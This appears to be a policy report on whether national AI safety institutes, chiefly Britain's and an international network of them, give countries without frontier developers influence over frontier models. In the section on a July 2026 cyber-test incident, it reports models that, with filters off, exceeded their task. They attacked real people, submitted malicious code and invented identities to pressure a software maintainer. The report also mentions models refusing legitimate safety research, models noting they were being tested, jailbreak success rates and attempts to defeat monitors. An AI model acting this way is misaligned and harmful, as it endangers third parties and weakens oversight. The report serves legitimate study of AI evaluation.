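# Do national AI safety institutes give states without frontier developers real influence over frontier models?

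## What companies promised at Bletchley and what the UK had received by mid-2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the United States announced a counterpart at about the same time, and other governments followed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. These institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of their testing depends on agreements with developers, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

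Few countries have such a company. In November 2023, the companies able to train models on that scale were in the United States, London or China, Matt Clifford told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford had just helped organise an international AI safety summit as the prime minister's representative. A non-developer state, one with no leading frontier developer under its jurisdiction, still bears the risks. If someone uses a model to help plan a cyber or biological attack, the victims may live outside the developer's country.

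A state without frontier developers cannot simply order a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model. The company, its staff and usually its computers are subject to the law of its home country, which for most leading developers is the United States. Other governments control access to their own markets, but this gives them leverage mainly once a product arrives there, and smaller markets give them less. Even the European Union's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell into the EU, exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, according to the summary in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

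That leaves voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may legally refuse. The valuable kind is pre-deployment access, permission to test a model before its release, because no one can take a model back once its developer has published it for anyone to download. In October 2025 a minister still described British testing as voluntary collaboration with the developers, in an answer reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

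Britain is a borderline case of a state without frontier developers. Google DeepMind was founded in London and has its headquarters there, and Clifford told the committee that no other country outside the United States had a world-leading frontier company. But Google owns DeepMind, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American. For most frontier models, the UK is in the same position as Canada or Singapore, though it has more money and started earlier.

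Influence over a frontier model can mean at least three things, and arguments about the institutes often run them together:

- Learning about the model: what it can do and how easily its safeguards break, preferably before the public has it.
- Getting the developer to change it, for example by repairing a safeguard that testers have broken.
- Delaying, restricting or stopping its release.

A government can know a great deal about a model and still have no way to change it or hold back its release. That knowledge helps officials prepare for the model, but it is much less than influence over it.

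### The text of the testing agreement

In June 2023, before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes (UK government, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). The access was for a new £100 million taskforce, which became UK AISI five months later.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, signed a general declaration about the risks of AI. A smaller session on the second day, to which Britain did not invite China, covered testing. The official record is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's outcomes. The governments listed in it are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. The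 companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. British officials spoke of nine companies, apparently counting Google and DeepMind as one.

In the Bletchley statement, all participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that it was critical for the risks of new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct their own safety testing. The statement does not commit any company to giving a government access to a model before release.

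The statement's wording on governments is worse for Britain than the publicity suggested. Governments recognised that they have an increasing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". They also planned to share the outcomes with countries where the model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Taken literally, this makes the US government responsible for ensuring that American models are tested, while the UK may be asked to help and may be told the results. The statement preserves every government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models deployed on its territory, but gives governments no right of access to those models.

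The participants also left out most of the practical terms. They did not define the next generation of models or agree on how long before release a tester would get one. They did not specify the depth of access, which can range from a chat window to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or what would happen if a test went badly.

Clifford gave the committee some of the details on 8 November. He said the broad principle was that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. If people would use it through a chatbot, testers would use a chatbot too. If customers could fine-tune it by training it further on their own data, testers should also be able to do so, and a model that anyone could download would need full testing. Britain was not asking for weights at that stage. It had secured what Clifford called logging-free access,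 so that the testers' questions, some of which drew on security expertise, would not be used in later models. Britain and the three leading labs were still negotiating detailed access agreements, which were "hugely complex" because of commercial, intellectual-property and security concerns. Clifford said the companies had entered the Bletchley agreement in good faith, but "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

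The government also did not design the institute to have a say over releases. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It would systematically assess a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, but without a pass mark. The department hoped that companies would act on risks governments identified, and was working on processes for that. Even full access on the best terms would therefore have given Britain only information and a chance to persuade companies.

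### What ministers said the companies had agreed

Ministers described a firmer deal. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". By 13 December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was using the agreement as a reason not to legislate yet. She told MPs in a further session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that a law takes about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months, whereas the testing agreement was already in place.

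Later accounts described a much firmer commitment than recognising the importance of collaboration. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". By May 2024, Greg Clark, the MP who chaired the committee, was describing the summit's outcome as an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute" (quoted in UKAuthority, *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*).

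Company leaders praised the UK's new institute in vague terms, and none of the four quoted here mentioned handing over an unreleased model. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the press release that closed the summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely". Hogarth later published similar praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The only sceptical comment in the press release came from Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

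Three companies had already pledged early access in June, according to Sunak. Hassabis and Amodei also lent their names to a press release in which the prime minister announced joint testing before release, and neither corrected him there. But in its founding paper for the institute, the government wrote that companies had pledged access to the old taskforce and that it "will seek" the same for the institute, which implies that it had not yet secured this. Most likely, the companies agreed in principle at Bletchley and left the terms to private contracts that nobody had finished writing.

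### The Politico report and the evidence against it

On 19 April 2024, Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put the deal into practice. Only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given it access to unreleased models. Politico based its reporting on OpenAI and Meta, which were both about to launch new models, on four people close to the matter. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without a pre-release test by UK AISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* called Claude 3 the most powerful model then available to the public.

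Two executives spoke on the record and gave quite different reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was working with UK AISI on how such testing might be done, and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His objection is practical and matches Clifford's account of the contracts. Testing also delays releases. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, at a time when it had little competition, and Clifford had warned the committee that commercial pressure would make such a delay harder to repeat. These problems can ease as lawyers settle terms and testers get faster.

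Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to the whole arrangement. He said companies could not satisfy separate demands in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's "principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". Better British testing would not overcome this objection, because a company that deals with only one government before a release has good reason to choose the one that can legislate against it. Other states then depend on what that government passes on. Clegg's position was also close to the division of labour in the Bletchley text, which was awkward for the UK.

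The official record suggests that the institute had some access to models before release. Hogarth announced on 5 February that it had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies", but did not name the companies. A day later, the *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the trade association techUK, gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. It cited no source, and techUK may have taken the names from the Bletchley list. Two days before Politico's article, Clark, the committee chair, asked Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had had access to the models about to come out, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan answered that testing before and after deployment was under way, but would not go into specifics (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

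A month after the article, the institute's claims had become more modest. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), dated 20 May, Hogarth wrote that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". This was a single model, which the chancellor had already mentioned in the Budget. Hogarth wrote that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-deployment testing and that more details would follow. He now described their Bletchley agreement as one "to collaborate on safety evaluations". The test results that the institute published that day all came from models already available to the public.

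A commenter in an online discussion of the Politico article directly contradicted it, reporting that people at UK AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had said privately that it was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release. Those people could not easily say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This is weak evidence because it is anonymous hearsay, and the commenter had learned nothing about what the companies had committed to. Politico's sources were also anonymous, but it had four of them and published the report under its own name.

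Clark's remark to Politico and the denial from insiders may both be mostly right, since Anthropic could have released Claude 3 untested in March and been arranging access to its next model in April. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their pledges, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, while OpenAI had shared models after launch but it was unclear whether it had also done so before. An untested model doesn't prove that a company refused access, because UK AISI may not have requested every model. It said in February that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every release and was choosing models by their estimated risk (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It had 23 technical researchers that month and just over 30 in May.

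By mid-2024, Britain had learned something from testing at least one frontier model before release, and probably models from two developers. But neither of the year's progress reports records a developer changing a model or moving a release date because of what British testers found. The only company whose early cooperation nobody disputed was Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The UK had no legal power to compel the company, so the access was voluntary, but it is poor evidence of what a government could expect with no frontier developer based in its country.

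Whether any company broke a promise depends on which account of Bletchley one accepts. No company did under the chair's statement, but under Sunak's account, a company that released a frontier model without offering it for testing had at least broken the spirit of the deal. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on 28 May that it would undermine the institute's mission if the institute could not get access to unreleased models. It asked the government to list the models tested before deployment, say whether developers had changed them as a result or had declined to, and name any company that had refused access. Those answers would have settled most of the argument, but ministers have continued to treat such details as confidential. When asked in January 2026 whether the institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the government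 replied that it gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

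## What the UK institute's tests have changed since 2024

UK AISI's access grew considerably after the disputes of early 2024. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", in the words of the 2025–26 annual report from Britain's technology department (DSIT, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that every test before release still depended on the developer's goodwill.

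### The agreements

According to UK AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. In principle this gave Britain a second route to American models, through the developers' home government.

The institute also made its own arrangements with companies. Its updates describe voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security (September 2025), a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). The institute says the Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

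UK AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which lets it support their safety-related decisions. The tests are better evidence of what this access means in practice than the announcements are.

### A test from start to finish

First the developer supplies the model, which can be a pre-release snapshot, as it was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Companies usually run their strongest public models behind classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour, which make it harder to test what the underlying model can do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers let the institute, as a "trusted testing partner", switch these classifiers off. That goes beyond the 2023 principle of testing a model in the form the public would get.

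The testers then choose how thoroughly to examine the model. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three tiers of testing, which the institute was still piloting. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
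| Standard | Adapt prompts and tools to the model, devise new attacks, bring in some outside expertise | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes measure how much it helps people with a task | Several weeks |

Testing a model at all three tiers would take more than a month. If a developer hands it over two weeks before launch, the testers may complete little more than the light tier, which the institute considers low in accuracy. So the company's timetable limits what the government can learn, even when the company cooperates fully.

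A typical cyber task is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. The testers connect the model to software tools so that it can work as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. A program can score the result. For open-ended questions, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, another language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts, and the institute calibrates those grades against human ones. The institute then compares the scores with those of people or earlier models.

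A model's failure in such a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because somebody with more time, better tools or further training of the model might succeed. The institute returned to this problem in a July 2026 briefing, warning that low-budget tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

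The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and counterparts abroad, according to a UK government factsheet. The developer can then repair a safeguard, restrict the model or release it unchanged. In 2024 the institute had begun to define capability thresholds that should trigger action, but it thought the science was too immature for tests to certify a model as safe.

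### What developers did with the findings

The institute published its first detailed pre-deployment results in November 2024, after testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart. With access to bioinformatics tools, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked.

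Anthropic released the model even though Britain had learned beforehand that it was strong in a sensitive field and that its safeguards were easy to beat. The institute noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems, so holding back this one might not have achieved much. The test is an example of influence of the first degree, which is learning about a model.

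A later series of tests looked at what models choose to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research at all. This is useful for Anthropic to know, since such refusals slow the research down, but it is hardly a reason to stop a release.

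There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or restricting a release because of a UK AISI finding. The closest case came in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious software vulnerabilities, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. UK AISI tested the preview version and found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Soon afterwards, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The British results supported Anthropic's concern, but Anthropic made the decision itself, and nothing public suggests that the institute prompted it.

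The evidence for the second degree, getting a developer to change a model, is better. In December 2025 the UK government (2025) said that the institute was already helping companies "identify and fix vulnerabilities before their AI systems are widely used". Safeguards did become stronger. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tried.

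The institute probably deserves some of the credit, because it attacks these safeguards and reports the results to their developers. It is hard to tell how much, since developers also have their own testers and many other reasons to make jailbreaks harder, and comparing two models cannot separate these causes.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" through pre-deployment tests, citing the annual report. In that report, the permanent secretary's statement and the entries on the institute's performance give figures for models tested and technical staff, but not for vulnerabilities. In a March 2026 answer to Parliament, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that testing had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities".

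"Dozens" of vulnerabilities is plausible, and may be too low, given that no system has withstood the testers, but the number depends on what is counted. Raconteur, a British business magazine, credits the institute with an exercise in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Someone could count each of those as a vulnerability, or count only the techniques that produced them, or only the underlying weaknesses in the models. A count of flaws found also does not show how many the developers repaired, or whether they did so before release, and judging influence requires knowing both.

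### The July 2026 incident

While comparing a new simulated network with an older one in late July 2026, the institute ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge using seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in nine of its 43 test runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

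The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. But agents with the correct instructions sometimes did the same thing.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was real and unconnected with the test did not reduce the attacks. Other companies' models gave similar results, so it is hard to dismiss the episode as one company's mistake or one badly written prompt.

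This test is a good example of what a state can learn from privileged access. A member of the public could not have run it, because the public versions of these models have their filters on. The finding also led Anthropic to investigate and to publish *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as the institute's follow-up. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how far their behaviour outside a test has improved.

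The incident reflected less well on the institute as a host for dangerous experiments. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general network monitoring. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

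The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Staff also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour they might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

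Developers also reconsidered what they give testers. Anthropic had just disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems after an outside partner's misconfigured test left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both sets of events. The company temporarily stopped outside cyber testing of unreleased models and resumed it with new requirements for testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards, and of what should make a tester stop.

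These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that a company can suspend a government tester's access for as long as it thinks necessary after an accident, even one that happened elsewhere. They make access harder to get, too, because an institute that wants a frontier model with its filters off now has to show that it can contain the model, which is hard for a small team.

### How METR's access compares

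METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has recently obtained what looks like deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it had earlier given METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an inquiry into Anthropic's own testing incidents.

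UK AISI mostly examines models that companies have handed over. It also sees some of what happens inside the companies. In July 2026 it described attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems. But METR's staff can follow how Anthropic uses and supervises its models day to day. Such access matters more as companies use unreleased models in their own research. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned in October that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

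The British institute also has the advantages of working with several developers and being able to draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which few nonprofits can match. But METR got its place inside Anthropic without government backing, so being a state does not seem to be what persuades a company to give a tester access, and neither tester can stop a release.

### Staff, money and software

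UK AISI can offer companies skilled labour. It now has more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024, along with £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The government says the institute's testing team is the largest of any state-backed AI body. Its security experts test a developer's safeguards by attacking them, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it. A country that can fund only a handful of testers has much less to bargain with.

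Such a country can still use British tools. In April 2024 UK AISI published Inspect, free software for building and running model tests. Inspect sends tasks to a model, provides tools for agents and grades the results. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 UK AISI released more of its engineering methods as a "playbook" and showed it to fellow institutes in Seoul in July, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

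This is real influence over how other governments measure AI, and it may outlast any particular access agreement, but it does not give anyone access to an unreleased model. An institute without access agreements can run Inspect on open-weight models, which anyone may download, without asking a developer to remove the filters. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models therefore give a small state a useful way to study dangerous capabilities, but only some months after the release of the closed models that first had them.

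## What the International Network gave its smaller members

Most states without a frontier developer have less to offer companies than Britain does, so they have good reason to work together. A company that would ignore a request from Kenya or Canada might answer one from ten governments, and a small institute could learn from tests it could not run alone.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The same ten countries and European Union that appear in the Bletchley testing statement signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They also said their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", but this wording is too weak for a small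 state to rely on.

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September the US government named Kenya as the last of the initial members. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join.

The ten members first met in San Francisco that November, with the US institute in the chair. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Their mission statement described the Network as a forum for technical experts. They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Neither the Seoul text nor the launch fact sheet from NIST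 (2024), the standards agency that houses the US institute, obliges a member to share a model or a finding, and neither gives the Network any power over companies.

The launch also brought "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, rather than for a common testing team. South Korea's contribution was $1.8 million a year for four years, but the total seems to count only the first year. Australia promised about $1.4 million a year, the US government $3.8 million, and two foundations and an industry-backed fund a little over $4 million between them.

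At the same time, the US announced a taskforce to test advanced models for nuclear, biological, cyber and other national security risks. It included the US institute, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and other American bodies, but no other Network member. So from the start, the US kept its most sensitive testing to itself and worked with the Network mainly on methods.

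According to CSIS, the US stood to gain because the Network would help shape safety practices that would mostly affect American companies. It would also seat American officials beside the EU's AI Office, which was about to draw up codes of practice for those companies. Smaller members might hope to influence American models through the Network, but the US could also use it to influence other governments' rules.

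### The new name and the work of 2026

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK Government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become Network Coordinator.

The US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, remained a member, but its stated aims were national. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that the institute's participation aimed at practices that "reflect American values", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". So a small state could not expect the institute to press American companies on its behalf.

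The Network's published work in 2026 has been guidance. In February its members listed practices they agreed on for automated tests and questions they had not settled. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs.

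Smaller members have had some say in the guidance. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper to accompany it. The papers cover testing whole AI systems rather than bare models, what evaluators should disclose, and what to prioritise when resources are short. But American influence is strong too. NIST noted that the February consensus reflected many of its institute's efforts, and UK AISI says the July document builds most notably on a NIST publication.

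### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's part in them and found no later exercises as of October 2026.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which they finished in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts and on its abilities in several languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if governments want to compare their findings. Other members contributed "input", but the pilot report does not specify what.

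Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its larger part, which tested safeguards in ten languages. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran all the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes checked the grades.

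Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but the results stayed within about 10–15% of those in English. The native speakers found problems that an English-only test would have missed. In Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. The automatic grader was also unreliable. According to Adan and colleagues, it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones.

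The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the Network's largest. This time the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and the UK led the tests on cybersecurity.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed the fraud and leakage tests only about 40% of the time in English. An agent could pass by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a harmful instruction hidden in a file, or asking for clarification when a harmless request was risky. The best results in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas the highest rates in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%. The figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, and the organisers deliberately used few guardrails.

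For the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking challenges under varying conditions. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. An institute new to this work could learn a good deal from such results, but mostly about how to run a test.

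The models the organisers named were already available to the public. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all open-weight models, as were both models in the cyber part of the third exercise. One closed model in the fraud and leakage part may be an exception. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it only "Model A" in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, but they cite its developer's statement about the languages it handles, which suggests it was a released product.

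The joint tests therefore seem to have given smaller members little or no access beyond what companies gave the public, but they did provide labour and computing power. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes expensive hardware, and a small institute might reasonably prefer to let Singapore do it.

The organisers also became less willing to name the models they tested. They named the one model in the pilot. In the second exercise they named both models in the multilingual part but did not say which had produced which results, and in the third they named none. This was defensible, since they were studying methods rather than ranking products, but the published results therefore put little public pressure on any particular developer. Withholding the names also makes mistakes harder to catch. Seah and colleagues report that "Model E" did worse in the cyber tests when set to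 give more random answers, while UK AISI's summary attributes this to "Model F". Without the models' names, an outsider cannot rerun the test to find out which is right.

### What each country did

The seven smaller countries had quite different roles. The table shows in how many of the three exercises Adan and colleagues found a documented role of each kind.

| Country | Led | Ran models | Main contributions |
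|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Main language and fraud tests, guides for human reviewers, analysis |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Co-led the multilingual tests, ran its own in Japanese |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Own tests in Mandarin, cyber tests on agents |
| France | 0 | 1 | A cyber benchmark, new tasks for agents, variations on the tests |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Korean translation and analysis, variations on the tests |
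| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translation and analysis in Cantonese and Farsi |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Kiswahili translation and analysis, ten new fraud tasks |

A zero means only that no such role appears in the published reports. The pilot report names only its three leaders, and all the reports may describe leaders' work more fully than other members' work.

Singapore is the best example of what a small state can achieve here. It has no leading frontier developer, yet it helped lead every exercise, used its own software, Moonshot, to run the largest tests, and wrote the guides that other countries' reviewers followed. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) describes a test of how agents handle sensitive data, which Singapore completed with South Korea alone in January 2026. The two countries found that agents could leak data during routine work even when nobody was trying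 to make them. Two members without frontier developers can evidently organise useful tests without the US or the UK.

Kenya's experience was more mixed. In the second exercise its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third they also wrote ten tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, so an international test covered risks that matter in Kenya. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. The automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers most in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, and no Indian institute took part to check the last two.

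Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", meaning that a country can supply much of a test's content but cannot repeat the test, change it or decide what counts as a harm. Canada is rich and also has no documented run of a model, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to specialise in languages.

The joint exercises gave these countries some influence over how governments test AI, but not much over the models themselves. Vij and colleagues included lessons for developers in their report. Google or Mistral could have used these lessons to improve later models, but neither company had to.

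A government can also negotiate directly with a developer, as Britain did, and the joint exercises provide no evidence about such deals. Members may also share findings privately. UK AISI shares some of its results with counterparts abroad, so a smaller institute may have learned more about unreleased models than appears in any joint report. It is impossible to judge how useful this is without knowing what Britain shares, with whom and how soon.

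### Should smaller states try to influence frontier models?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says he expects advanced AI to be developed in the US and China, and he calls all other countries middle powers. He thinks middle powers mostly should not try to steer that development from outside, because such attempts are failing and will get harder. He argues that foreign technology rules used to advance quietly through mid-level officials, but that AI is now too prominent for this and no American government will want others to dictate terms to its companies.

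Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss AI safety as a foreign imposition and leads governments elsewhere to distrust advocates who would spend scarce national leverage on a global cause. He would rather those advocates help their own countries resist AI-assisted crime and terrorism, cope with lost jobs and revenue, and avoid conflicts over the technology.

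Leicht mainly has laws, treaties and threats in mind, and the Network has used none of these, so its record cannot confirm that outside influence is hopeless. Britain's experience is some evidence against the strongest version of his view, since UK AISI has probably helped companies strengthen their safeguards without the power to compel them. But Britain did this largely with its own staff and agreements, not through the Network.

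CSIS argued that the institutes could achieve more by pooling their work, since they could divide up tasks and avoid duplicating research. Common definitions and tests would also spare companies from having to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. This would answer part of Nick Clegg's objection to separate national demands, although he preferred to deal mainly with the US institute.

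CSIS also compared the institutes to the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars. Carmakers advertise good ratings, so they have a commercial reason to build safer cars. Similar ratings could in principle work for AI, and they would suit states that have customers but no developers. But buyers need to know which product got which rating, so the Network would have to start publishing results by name, and companies might then become less willing to cooperate.

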